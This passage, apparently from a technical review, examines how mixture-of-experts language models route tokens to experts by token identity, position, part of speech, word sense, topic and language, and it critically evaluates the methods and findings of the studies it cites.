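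*OLMoE* also reports that Mixtral specializes less by vocabulary than OLMoE does, and suggests that Mixtral's specialization by domain is weak because the model was upcycled. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of upcycling. Mixtral also has only 8 experts per layer, while OpenMoE has 32 and DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE have 64, so each Mixtral expert has to handle a wider range of tokens. A fairer test would compare an upcycled model with one trained from scratch, using the same data and number of experts.

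### How strongly tokens and experts go together

*OLMoE* defines vocabulary specialization as the share of a token's occurrences routed to a given expert. The examples below are from layer 7 and count only the top expert for each occurrence. The chance level is 1.6%.

| Expert | Tokens and the share of their occurrences it receives |
|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus 98%, pray 81%, Lord 76%, Christ 65% |
| 43 | Iraq 95%, Lebanon 90%, Asia 87%, western 86% |
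| 3 | brother 91%, daughter 78%, father 72%, boy 61% |
| 48 | compared 42%, Then 41%, instead 33% |

Token identity strongly predicts a token's top expert but doesn't fully determine it. About two in five occurrences of "boy" have a different top expert from the rest, even though "boy" is among the tokens most concentrated in one expert.

The lists also show a link between vocabulary and subject. Expert 3, which receives many family words, is among the three most active experts in layer 7 for text from books. Expert 4 receives units and measurements, such as "sq" and "GHz", and is active for scientific papers and code. *OLMoE* concludes that specialization by domain is closely related to specialization by vocabulary because domains have characteristic words, much as Xue and colleagues argued for expert 21.

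Vocabulary specialization is higher in OLMoE's later layers, where it is also stronger for the token the model is about to predict than for the token it has just read. This complicates the claim that context doesn't matter, because the prediction depends on context. For example, a model might predict "bank" after "the" in one sentence and "river" in another. If the prediction affects the route, the two occurrences of "the" can go to different experts.

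Recent work still finds experts with recognizable token lists. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes a layer that uses some entries of the hidden state as routing scores instead of computing them with a separate router matrix. In about 4.5 million tokens of web text, the lists for early layers were noisy, but those from the middle layers onward showed stable groups of punctuation marks, numbers and function words. But the lists rank tokens by raw count, which favours common tokens.

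### How well the claim has held up

Xue and colleagues plotted the third of OpenMoE's four expert layers by default because they had seen no significant differences between layers. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE's routing may have seemed independent of context because the results were not broken down by layer. They measured each layer of Qwen3.5 separately and found that token identity dominated in the first layers and context mattered more in the middle ones. But OpenMoE's third expert layer is in the second half of the network. If OpenMoE followed the same pattern, that layer should have shown more influence from context than an early one.

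Wang and colleagues instead believe that OpenMoE's result comes from insufficient training, but they did not test this. They recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used for the token "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts.

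OpenMoE was a weak model. It scored about 26% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. But two of Xue and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with the explanation. The routes of "ed" and "an" hardly changed between 200 billion tokens of training and the end, and DeepSeekMoE, a better model trained on a dataset of 2 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. A direct test would measure how much context changes a token's route in copies of one model saved at successive points in training.

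The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, because they compare routes with different baselines. Suppose a layer has 32 experts and selects one per token, and that it sends "apple" to expert 5 in 70% of contexts and to expert 9 in the rest. This would look like very strong specialization in a plot like Xue and colleagues', since an even spread would give each expert about 3%. But a researcher who compared one context of each kind would find no overlap between the routes, and the routing of "apple" would seem to depend entirely on context.

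*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) tests whether routes reflect more than token identity. A Qwen model solved ten mathematics problems repeatedly, and the study compared the experts that produced the marker at the end of each solution. The marker was always the same token, but its routes clustered by problem, and less than 5% of neighbouring routes came from a different problem. The study concludes that token identity is not enough to determine the route. This may not follow, because a language model produces each token while processing the one before it, and that input token could have differed between problems.

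*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* instead holds the input tokens fixed, repeating the neuron comparison described earlier with only the tokens that occurred in all 18 groups of text. The selected neurons still overlapped more within domains than between them, by 37 to 43 percentage points, which is 74% to 91% of the difference with all tokens included. If only token identity mattered, the difference should have almost disappeared.

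This is good evidence that context affects how a token is processed, but weaker evidence that it affects routing, because two occurrences of a token can go to the same expert and still activate different neurons there. The comparison also uses only the 6 to 11 distinct tokens that occurred in every group.

### Position in the text

A token's route could also depend on its position in the text, which is neither surface form nor meaning. The router doesn't receive the position directly, but attention depends on the distances between tokens, so information about position can enter the hidden state before it reaches the router. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argue in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* that routers use this information alongside the content.

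To separate position from content, researchers measured how often Switch Transformer and OLMoE used each expert at each position, averaged over about 500,000 documents. Differences in content should largely cancel out, so if position had no effect, each expert's rate of use should be roughly the same at every position. The averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of content if the texts start at the beginning of documents, where titles and introductions are common.

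In Switch Transformer, some experts were much more active than others over long stretches of positions. In OLMoE, the experts' activation rates only fluctuated around a stable average. Bershatsky and Oseledets suggest that the difference arises because Switch Transformer selects a single expert per token, or possibly because of a software bug.

Another possible cause is a limit on how many tokens each expert can process. Xue and colleagues found that when an expert in OpenMoE is full, the layer skips the later tokens assigned to it. In conversations and multilingual text, this happened to a large share of the tokens near the end. The versions of Switch Transformer in the position study limited each expert to 64 tokens. If the study counted only tokens that the experts processed, the counts could vary with position even if the router's scores did not.

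Bershatsky and Oseledets also trained a probe to predict a token's position in a 256-token sequence from the hidden states just before OLMoE's first router. The probe was a linear classifier, so it was about as complex as the router.

| What the probe predicted | Options | Chance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second half | 2 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Which quarter | 4 | 25% | 75.9% |
| Which sixteenth | 16 | 6.3% | 41.8% |
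| Exact position | 256 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Even or odd position | 2 | 50% | 49.9% |

The hidden state thus contains a rough indication of position, though not whether the position is even or odd. This information is available to the router, but the router may not use it, since training might have made the router's rows orthogonal to the directions in which position varies. Applying the probe to the router logits instead would show how much of the information they retain.

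Third, the researchers measured how long an expert stays active over consecutive tokens. These runs were longer than random selection would produce, especially in the middle layers. But neighbouring tokens also share a topic and much of their context, so long runs could reflect position, content or both. A more direct test would place the same passage after different amounts of unrelated text and compare its routes, repeating this with many different unrelated texts to average out the effects of their content.

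Bershatsky and Oseledets suggest that developers could assign experts by position alone, which would remove the need for load balancing. Roller and colleagues had already tried this in 2021. With position-based assignment, their model's perplexity was 25.07, slightly worse than the 24.90 of the model without experts, while the fixed table based on token IDs reached 23.16. Position may influence a learned router, but choosing experts by position alone did not help in that experiment.

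## Grouping by part of speech

Some token lists from early routers, such as OpenMoE's group of "can", "will" and "would", look like grammatical classes. Several studies examine whether different words of the same class share experts, but hardly any test whether a word such as "run" goes to different experts as a noun and as a verb.

### Encoder and decoder experts in ST-MoE

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes a model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. In training, special marker tokens replaced some stretches of the encoder's text, and the decoder had to supply the missing words. The encoder and decoder each had six mixture-of-experts layers, with 32 experts per layer. The researchers ran a batch of text through the model and examined the tokens each expert received. Some encoder experts seemed to specialize.

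| Researchers' label | Encoder layer | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 1 | died, falling, identified, left, said, place |
| Conjunctions and articles | 3 and 6 | the, and, a, than |
| Proper names | 1 | Mart, Kent, Colin, Ken, Angel, Now |
| Counting and numbers | 1 | 37, Seven, 2012, few, we, dead |
| Visual descriptions | 0 | dark, upper, blue, bright, over, her |

Other experts received mostly punctuation, and every layer had at least one that received mostly blank markers.

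The verb list is the best evidence for grouping by part of speech, because its 24 tokens include 20 different words. The conjunction and article lists mostly repeat "the", "and" and "a", as they would if the router responded only to token IDs. In a second model, trained on many languages, "for" and the French "pour" went to the same expert. Their spellings differ, but they also share a meaning, so part of speech may not be why they were grouped. *ST-MoE* warns that the researchers picked these examples out of many experts with no clear speciality.

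They found no meaningful specialities in the decoder. They compared the encoder and decoder by measuring the entropy of the routing of blank markers, which is higher when the markers are spread more evenly across experts. In the encoder, it ranged from 2.2 in the first expert layer, equivalent to an even spread over about nine experts, to 1.2 in the last, equivalent to about three. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, equivalent to about 30 of the 32 experts.

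*ST-MoE* suggests that the training task caused this. The model routes tokens in groups and balances the load within each group. Decoder groups were smaller (456 tokens against 2,048) and had a higher proportion of blank markers, which gave the experts less variety to specialize in. In the paper's example, the decoder writes "the store" and "milk", each after a marker, so two of the five tokens are markers. At that rate, perfect balancing would force the markers to fill about 13 of the 32 experts. The markers spread over the equivalent of 30, so balancing can explain only part of the result.

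Arnold and colleagues also found that routing in the decoder of Switch Transformer was less sensitive to word similarity than in the encoder. But that model learned from the same fill-in-the-blanks task, so the comparison can't show whether the task or the decoder is responsible. Most current language models have only a decoder and learn to predict the next token, so their input contains no blank markers. The weak specialization of these older decoders is therefore weak evidence about current models.

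*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) includes an early count by part of speech in a model that processes both images and text. In layer 14, one expert received nouns and adjectives but no verbs, prepositions or determiners. Other experts received a mix of parts of speech. Only three or four experts per layer handled text, because image tokens outnumbered text tokens by about 27 to 1.

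### Six models compared

Antoine and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They took 5,000 random English sentences from OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of texts with grammatical labels, and ran them through six models. Mixtral's tokenizer split the sample into 116,379 tokens. They gave each token the part-of-speech label of its word, so "human" and "ities" both counted as nouns when they formed "humanities".

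For each part of speech and each layer, they calculated the specialization score described earlier, the share of a category's routing that goes to its k favourite experts. They then averaged over the L layers and over 13 parts of speech, leaving out two very rare categories:

overall specialization = (1/13) Σ (1/L) Σ specialization(c, l), summed over the categories c and layers l

| Model | Experts selected | Specialization | Even routing | Difference in points |
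|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 26.9 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 25.2 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 36.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 34.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 32.2 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 36.3 |

Individual layers can be much more specialized. In one layer of Mixtral, two of the eight experts accounted for 87% of the routing of determiners.

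A few popular experts can inflate these scores, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a useful check. The average expert's divergence ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE. An expert that received only nouns, which make up 18% of the corpus, would score 1.7 (using natural logarithms). The most specialized expert in each layer averaged 1.92 in Qwen1.5-MoE but only 0.40 in Mixtral. Mixtral's experts can't specialize as much because each one receives a quarter of all tokens on average, which is more than all the nouns in the corpus.

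Punctuation had the highest specialization in all six models, averaging 63%. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" came next on average (54%), followed by interjections (53%) and determiners (50%). Nouns averaged 43%, verbs 39% and adverbs 37%.

Grouping by surface form would produce much the same order. If a router sent every occurrence of a word to the same k experts, a category with only one word would score 100%, and one with thousands of words would score much less because its words would be scattered over many experts. Punctuation, conjunctions and determiners consist of a few forms that recur constantly, while nouns, verbs and adverbs are far more varied. But nouns and verbs score well above what even routing would give, which averages 15% over the six models. The scores alone don't show whether different nouns share experts or whether a few common nouns and a few popular experts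 account for the excess.

Newer models show similar categories. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that some expert paths mostly carry punctuation, people's names, function words or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". "Said" and "explained" have different token IDs but are close in both meaning and grammar. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with 16 experts per layer, one expert received 71% of proper nouns. Names vary widely, so a few repeated tokens are unlikely to explain this. Capitalization might, because English names start with a capital letter and tokenizers usually give capitalized words their own token IDs.

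### Predicting part of speech from the path

Antoine and colleagues also trained a small neural network for each model to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path. Always guessing "noun" would be right 18% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with all selected experts | Accuracy with the top expert only |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DBRX | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.83 |
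| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OLMoE | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The networks most often mistook adjectives and adverbs for nouns or verbs, and symbols for punctuation or numbers.

The ranking of the models may partly reflect the input format. The network received the expert numbers as plain quantities, so expert 7 looked closer to expert 8 than to expert 40, although the numbering is arbitrary. This makes the task harder when there are more experts, and the three models with 60 or more experts per layer have the three lowest scores. A separate yes-or-no input for each expert would avoid the problem.

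The paths clearly contain a lot of information about part of speech, but guessing each word form's most common part of speech scores 0.91, better than any of the path classifiers. Antoine and colleagues reply that the path classifiers have a harder task because they aren't given the word. That is a fair defence of paths as a compact record of a token, but it doesn't show that routers group by part of speech. A classifier could recognise the word from its path and then, in effect, look up its usual part of speech.

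An accuracy well above 0.91 would have been evidence that routes reflect a word's part of speech in context. A lower accuracy is also consistent with routes that reflect only the word itself. Mixtral's 0.84, for example, could come from a classifier that uses only the word's identity and gets 92% of tokens right when the word has its usual part of speech and none right when it doesn't. It could equally come from a classifier that uses grammatical context and gets 84% right in both cases.

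Antoine and colleagues could separate these cases with their existing data. Their test set contains about 38,800 tokens, and guessing part of speech from word form should fail on roughly 3,500 of them. If the path classifier did nearly as well on those tokens as on the rest, surface form could not explain its accuracy.

### The split between training and test tokens

The researchers divided the sample token by token, so "human" could be in the training set while "ities", from the same occurrence of "humanities", was in the test set. The two tokens always have the same label and share nearly all of their context. If context gives them similar routes, the classifier can label the test token by matching its route to that of the training token.

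Repeated words probably matter more. Punctuation, determiners and prepositions make up 30% of the sample, and nearly all of those tokens are forms that must also have occurred many times in training. Splitting by sentence would keep the pieces of a word together, but "the" would still appear on both sides of the split. Keeping all occurrences of each word on one side would solve this, but words that share a token would also have to stay together. Otherwise the classifier might recognise "ities" in "humanities" from having seen it in another noun.

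*Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) counts only the first piece of each word. This stops long words from being counted several times, but it doesn't control for repeated words either.

### Which layers carry the information

Antoine and colleagues tested where in the path the information lies by retraining their classifiers with more and more layers removed from the beginning or the end. In DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, removing the first layers reduced accuracy more than removing the last ones. The researchers conclude that the earlier layers of these models contain more information about the token.

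This is expected if the classifiers rely on token identity. Hayashi and colleagues found that in the first layer of Qwen3.5, two occurrences of the same token had an average expert overlap of 0.83, with lower overlap in the middle layers. If the 2024 models behave similarly, a token is easiest to identify from their early layers. Those layers could also group tokens by part of speech.

Xiros and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern. They trained small models with eight experts per layer and measured how concentrated each part of speech was, on a scale from 0 for an even spread over the experts to 1 for a single expert:

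concentration = 1 − H / log₂ 8

Here H is the entropy, in bits, of the category's spread over the experts. For example, a category split evenly between two experts has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Averaged over the parts of speech, concentration was low in the earliest layers and rose with depth, both for an ordinary router and for a new design that scores each token by how it differs from the average token.

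The two results are compatible, because a path can identify a word's part of speech even if no single layer groups words that way. Suppose a model has two layers with two experts each and routes four words like this:

| Word | Part of speech | Expert in layer 1 | Expert in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | noun | 1 | 1 |
| shore | noun | 2 | 2 |
| sing | verb | 1 | 2 |
| arrive | verb | 2 | 1 |

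In each layer, every expert receives one noun and one verb, so the concentration is zero. But a classifier that sees the routing in both layers can identify each word and so get every part of speech right. High accuracy from early layers can come from identifying individual words in this way, while the higher concentration in later layers means that words of the same class go to the same experts more often.

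Concentration also depends on how varied the words in a category are. In the new design, it was 0.43 for coordinating conjunctions and determiners but 0.18 for nouns. Punctuation scored 0.20, although it came first in all six of the older models. This may be partly because Xiros and colleagues used the Pile, a collection of texts that includes a lot of code, where punctuation has many more uses than in ordinary sentences.

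Ternovtsii and Bilak controlled for frequency by checking whether very common content words, such as "time" and "city", were closer to function words or to other content words in the space their router uses. Grouping by grammar fitted better than grouping by frequency in all eight layers, and its advantage tended to grow with depth. This test gives better evidence than a concentration score because it measures how close different words are to one another. But the division between function words and content words is much coarser than the one between nouns and verbs.

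The increase with depth isn't universal. In the small bilingual model that Gopinath and colleagues trained, the mutual information between experts and their three grammatical categories was 0.052 in layer 1, 0.038 in layer 3, 0.115 in layer 5 and 0.021 in layer 7, the last layer.

### The ambiguous-word test

The most direct test uses words that can be a noun or a verb with nearly the same meaning, such as "run", "walk" and "visit". Token identity is then the same in both uses, and meaning barely changes. A researcher would collect many sentences for each word and compare the expert overlap within and between the two uses:

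effect = ½ [overlap(noun, noun) + overlap(verb, verb)] − overlap(noun, verb)

If routing depends only on the token ID, every overlap is 1 and the effect is 0. If the average overlap is 0.7 between two noun uses, 0.7 between two verb uses, and 0.4 between a noun use and a verb use, the effect is 0.3.

A router that responds to the previous word can seem to respond to part of speech, because nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to". Pairs of test sentences such as "they praised her run" and "they let her run" avoid this problem, because "her" comes just before "run" in both. The earlier words also have to settle the part of speech, since most current models can't look ahead. When such a model processes "human", the token could be the adjective "human" or the start of the noun "humanities". The labels in OntoNotes are based on the finished sentence, so even a router that followed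 grammar perfectly would sometimes fail to match them.

This test would show whether a word's route changes with its part of speech, but not whether different nouns share experts. To test for shared experts, the researcher could train a classifier to tell nouns from verbs by their routes and try it on words outside its training data. Success on new words would not show that the router uses context, because nouns tend to have similar embeddings, and a router that ignored context could still send many of them to the same experts. The strongest result would be a classifier that correctly labels both the noun and the verb "run" after training only on other words.

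No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this test on feed-forward experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) comes close in reporting that the colon takes different paths through gpt-oss-20b depending on its function, but the colon is punctuation in every case. Arnold and colleagues compared different senses of a word rather than different parts of speech.

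## Grouping by meaning: word sense, topic and language

Researchers use the phrase "semantic routing" for three patterns. A router may send a word to different experts depending on its sense, use different experts for different subjects, or send a sentence and its translation to the same experts. One pattern doesn't imply the others. A router with separate experts for English and French, for example, would send sentences with the same meaning to different experts. The texts that researchers compare usually differ in vocabulary too, so routing that didn't depend on meaning could produce some of the same results.

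### Two experiments on word sense

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for sensitivity to word sense. It is the final version of the paper that introduced the rescaled overlap score described earlier.

The first experiment used about 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" has different senses in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The researchers asked the model to define the target word in context, and wrote the start of its reply themselves, up to and including that word. They seem to have compared the routes for the word's occurrence in the reply.

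This prompt puts the whole sentence before the target word, so attention can reach all of it, and the words just before the target are always the same. But asking for a definition makes the word's sense unusually important, so the effect might be weaker when a model is only reading the sentence.

The second experiment changed one word in a sentence and kept the rest the same. The researchers took original words, each with two substitutes, from SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions. In a remark about a show, for example, "glorious" could be replaced by "splendid", which has an equivalent meaning, or by "notable", which doesn't. They checked whether the original word shared more experts with the equivalent substitute than with the other one.

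In both experiments and all six models, overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same (p < 0.001 in the first experiment and p < 0.0001 in the second).

The differences were small, however, at most about 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means identical sets. The last column of the table converts a difference of 0.06 into a number of experts.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Routed experts selected | Extra shared experts for a difference of 0.06 |
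|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 670 | 8 of 256 | 0.47 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 | 1 of 128 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 | 2 of 8 | 0.09 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 | 1 of 16 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 2 of 8 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 6 of 64 | 0.33 |

Even at the top of the range, keeping the meaning the same increases the overlap by less than half an expert out of eight in DeepSeek-R1. In the first experiment, overlap was high whether or not the senses matched, with scores of roughly 0.7 or more in the Mixtral models, as expected given that the target token and the words just before it were identical. Word sense seems to have some effect on routing, but other factors mostly determine it.

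These figures are averages over all layers, and the effect was stronger in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The Llama results were noisier because those models select only one routed expert, so two tokens either match completely or not at all. Larger models generally showed larger differences, but Llama-4-Scout showed a large one despite its moderate size.

Vocabulary could still partly explain these results. In the first experiment, the target token is the same in both sentences, but sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to be about similar things. A router could therefore pass the test by responding to the topic of the preceding text, without distinguishing senses. The second experiment rules out topic by keeping the sentence fixed, but a router that ignored context could pass it because "glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar embeddings. A router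 that responded to both topic and embeddings could pass both tests. Adding pairs in which a word keeps its sense but the subject changes would help separate sense from topic.

The "bank" example from Ternovtsii and Bilak has the same weakness, since rivers and central banks are different topics. They also report that the two "bank" tokens shared few experts, and that those were mostly associated with determiners and other function words. This would fit a split in which some experts handle grammar and others handle word sense, but it is a single example.

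### "Wait" in reasoning traces

Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that specialize in a type of reasoning. They collected about 200,000 tokens of output from DeepSeek-R1 as it played a simulation in which it had to work out how a crystal's properties determine its resonance frequency. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states entering the router in layer 7. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions in the hidden state, called features, each active on few inputs. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* also uses a sparse autoencoder, to build an index of specialization.

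The feature that was most active on "Wait" was also active on "bet", "probably", "attempt" and "fail". The researchers interpret it as uncertainty and double-checking, although it was also active on "notes", "output" and "3". For ten of these tokens, they list the five experts the router selected most often. Experts 133 and 136 each appear in eight of the ten lists, and the researchers conclude that experts also specialize by thought process.

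Their other lists make this doubtful. Expert 136 also appears in all ten lists for a feature that is active on "UUID", "formatted" and "559", so the router may select it often throughout this text. "Wait" and "wait" share only one of their five experts, although they are the same word. Capitalization or position in the sentence may explain this, but we would expect more overlap if the experts reflected a shared thought process. A baseline is missing for how often the router selects each expert across all the tokens in these traces.

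### Topic in Mixtral and OLMoE

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, checked whether any of Mixtral's experts specialized in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They ran the model on several parts of the Pile and counted how often the router selected each expert in the first, middle and last layers. They found no obvious pattern by topic. The router selected each expert at very similar rates for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The rates differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, mainly in the first and last layers, and the researchers attribute this to the set's artificial and limited language.

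Jiang and colleagues did find regularities in form. In Python code, "self" often went through a single expert, as did "Question" in English text. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. They describe this as syntactic behaviour, but the indentation result would also fit grouping by surface form, because indentation, like punctuation, consists of only a few distinct tokens.

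Consecutive tokens also shared experts more often than chance would predict. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among eight types of text.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one selected expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 46% |

Token identity cannot easily explain the high rates in the middle layer, because neighbouring tokens are usually different. Context might, since neighbouring tokens share most of it. But the rates were similar for all types of text, so they are not evidence that experts specialise by subject.

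The counts by subject could also hide an effect of topic. Suppose "cell" goes to expert 1 in most texts but to expert 2 in biology, and another common word does the opposite. The totals for biology would look like those for other subjects, even though the routing of both words depends on the subject. Mixtral's result is evidence against experts being reserved for particular subjects, but the expert chosen for a given word could still depend on the subject.

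*OLMoE* reports that the share of tokens each expert receives varies much more by domain in OLMoE than in Mixtral. In OLMoE's first layer, one expert was among the eight selected for nearly 100% of tokens from arXiv papers, against a chance level of 12.5%. In layer 7, arXiv papers and code from GitHub often activated the same experts. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts. In Mixtral, each expert's share stayed close to the chance level of 25% for every domain and layer.

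The router probably sends arXiv papers to one expert because of something in the context, which could be the subject or the LaTeX formatting. *OLMoE* links specialization by domain to vocabulary, but vocabulary alone doesn't explain this expert well. The expert receives nearly every token of the papers, including common ones such as "the", "of" and commas. If token identity alone determined the route, it would receive those common tokens everywhere and so process a large share of general web text, which is hard to reconcile with the more even distribution of web text across experts.

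Lasy and colleagues repeated Mixtral's test on a newer model. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens:

preference = share of the expert's tokens from the source / share of all tokens from the source

If GitHub supplies 5% of all tokens but 15% of an expert's tokens, that expert's preference for GitHub is 3. Some randomly chosen experts had strong preferences for GitHub or arXiv. Lasy and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from individual experts and look at the whole layer instead. If each source had dedicated experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high. They also point out that experts might specialise in categories that cut across the Pile's sources, or in syntax.

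Herbst, Wermter and Lee support that possibility in *The Expert Strikes Back*. After automatically interpreting hundreds of experts, they conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than acting as broad subject specialists or simple token processors. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would be used often on arXiv papers, whatever their subject.

### A few experts for every subject

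In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in all subjects. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as physics and the humanities, and ran the questions through three models. For each domain and layer, they averaged the routing weights and took the k highest-ranked experts, where k is the number the model selects per token. They then measured how much these sets of experts overlapped between domains.

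They also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all experts receive the same weight and close to 1 if one expert receives almost all of it. For comparison, the last column shows the value for a router that always selects the same experts and weights them equally.

| Model | Experts selected | Overlap between domains | Gini coefficient | Gini for one fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
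| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.07 or less. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts that consistently rank highly across domains a "standing committee". Each layer's committee has one to five experts, which together receive 14% to 71% of the routing weight.

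The method could have produced this result. By default, the researchers recorded the route of only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words, such as "Answer:". If these prompts did, the study compared occurrences of a single token, and a router that grouped tokens purely by surface form would use the same experts in every domain, which would hide any differences between subjects. The Gini coefficients fit this explanation, since they are only slightly above those for one fixed set of experts.

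The study's examples of individual tokens could also reflect grouping by surface form. The router sent "Which", "What", "the" and "in" to the same committee members in several domains, but spread chemical symbols and financial terms over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that committees handle reasoning and grammar, while other experts handle specialized knowledge. But any router that sent each common word to its usual experts would use those experts in every domain.

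A second test used web text in ten languages, which avoids the multiple-choice format. The researchers again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. In the 14 layers with published results for both tests, only eight of the 28 committee members for web text also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one, so some experts seem important for very different texts. But most of the committee changes with the material, which weakens the claim that it serves all domains.

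Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut the share of MMLU questions the model answered correctly from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts that were used equally often, so the drop may not be specific to committees.

### The search for domain experts

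Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, instead looked for experts that prefer one domain. They ran Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on dialogue from a television comedy, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems. They scored each expert in each domain:

score = (1 − H) × A

A is how often the router selects the expert in that domain, and H measures the router's uncertainty about the expert, based on its gate weight. An expert scores highly if the router selects it often and with low uncertainty. A generally popular expert can score highly in all three domains, so identifying a domain preference requires comparing its scores across domains.

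Hu and colleagues found that only a minority of experts had strong domain preferences. The tokens associated with these experts included "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty" for MMLU, and "percent", "average" and "multiple" for mathematics. These words are characteristic of their domains, so vocabulary alone could explain the preferences. A better test would count only tokens that occur in every domain, as in the neuron comparison described earlier.

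When Hu and colleagues increased the router's scores for domain experts, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by about 0.5 to 2 percentage points in the three models. However, they report exactly the same accuracies when they instead increased the scores of "driver" experts, which they had selected for their influence on the model's output. Either the two groups contain the same experts for mathematics or one set of figures is a mistake, so these results provide little evidence about domain experts in particular.

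### Languages across the layers

In OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues found clearer routing differences between natural languages than between programming languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how routing differences between natural languages change from layer to layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. It used the same sentences in English and 12 other languages to keep the subject matter constant.

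The tokens of a sentence and its translation don't line up one to one. The researchers therefore averaged the routing weights p over the L tokens of each sentence:

q = (1/L) Σ pₜ, summed over the tokens t

They compared each sentence's average with that of its English version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is 0 if the two distributions are identical. They also adjusted it for differences between layers in how evenly the router spreads its weights.

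Routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In Phi-3.5-MoE, it appeared only with the first two layers excluded, because the first layer used the same few experts for all languages. In OLMoE, whose training data is English, French and Chinese showed the pattern but most languages did not. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also reports that early and late layers are language-specific while the middle layers are shared. It adds that languages with little training data rely more on experts that other languages don't use.

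Different vocabulary could explain much of the divergence between languages in the early and late layers. Early hidden states are close to the embeddings, and different languages mostly use different tokens. The model uses late hidden states to predict the next token, which is usually in the same language. Bandarkar and colleagues say that similar routing in these layers is unsurprising for related languages because their tokens overlap. Related languages such as Bengali and Assamese also had more similar routes in the middle layers.

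Shared vocabulary is a poor explanation for the similarity in the middle layers, because a Chinese sentence and its English translation have few tokens in common. But the router may not be grouping sentences by meaning either. If the middle layers used much the same mix of experts for all ordinary text, a Chinese sentence would resemble any English sentence, not just its translation. Comparing each sentence with both its translation and unrelated English sentences would show whether this happens. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports groups of tokens with similar functions across languages, but finds them using whole expert paths.

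The models also tended to perform better in languages that they routed more like English. In OLMoE's middle layers, a language's divergence from English correlated with accuracy on a reading test in that language at −0.80 to −0.95. The correlation was weaker in gpt-oss, at −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, which the models hardly understand, the divergence stayed high throughout. This suggests that a model has to process a language reasonably well before it can use the shared experts, although the amount of training data probably affects both routing and accuracy.

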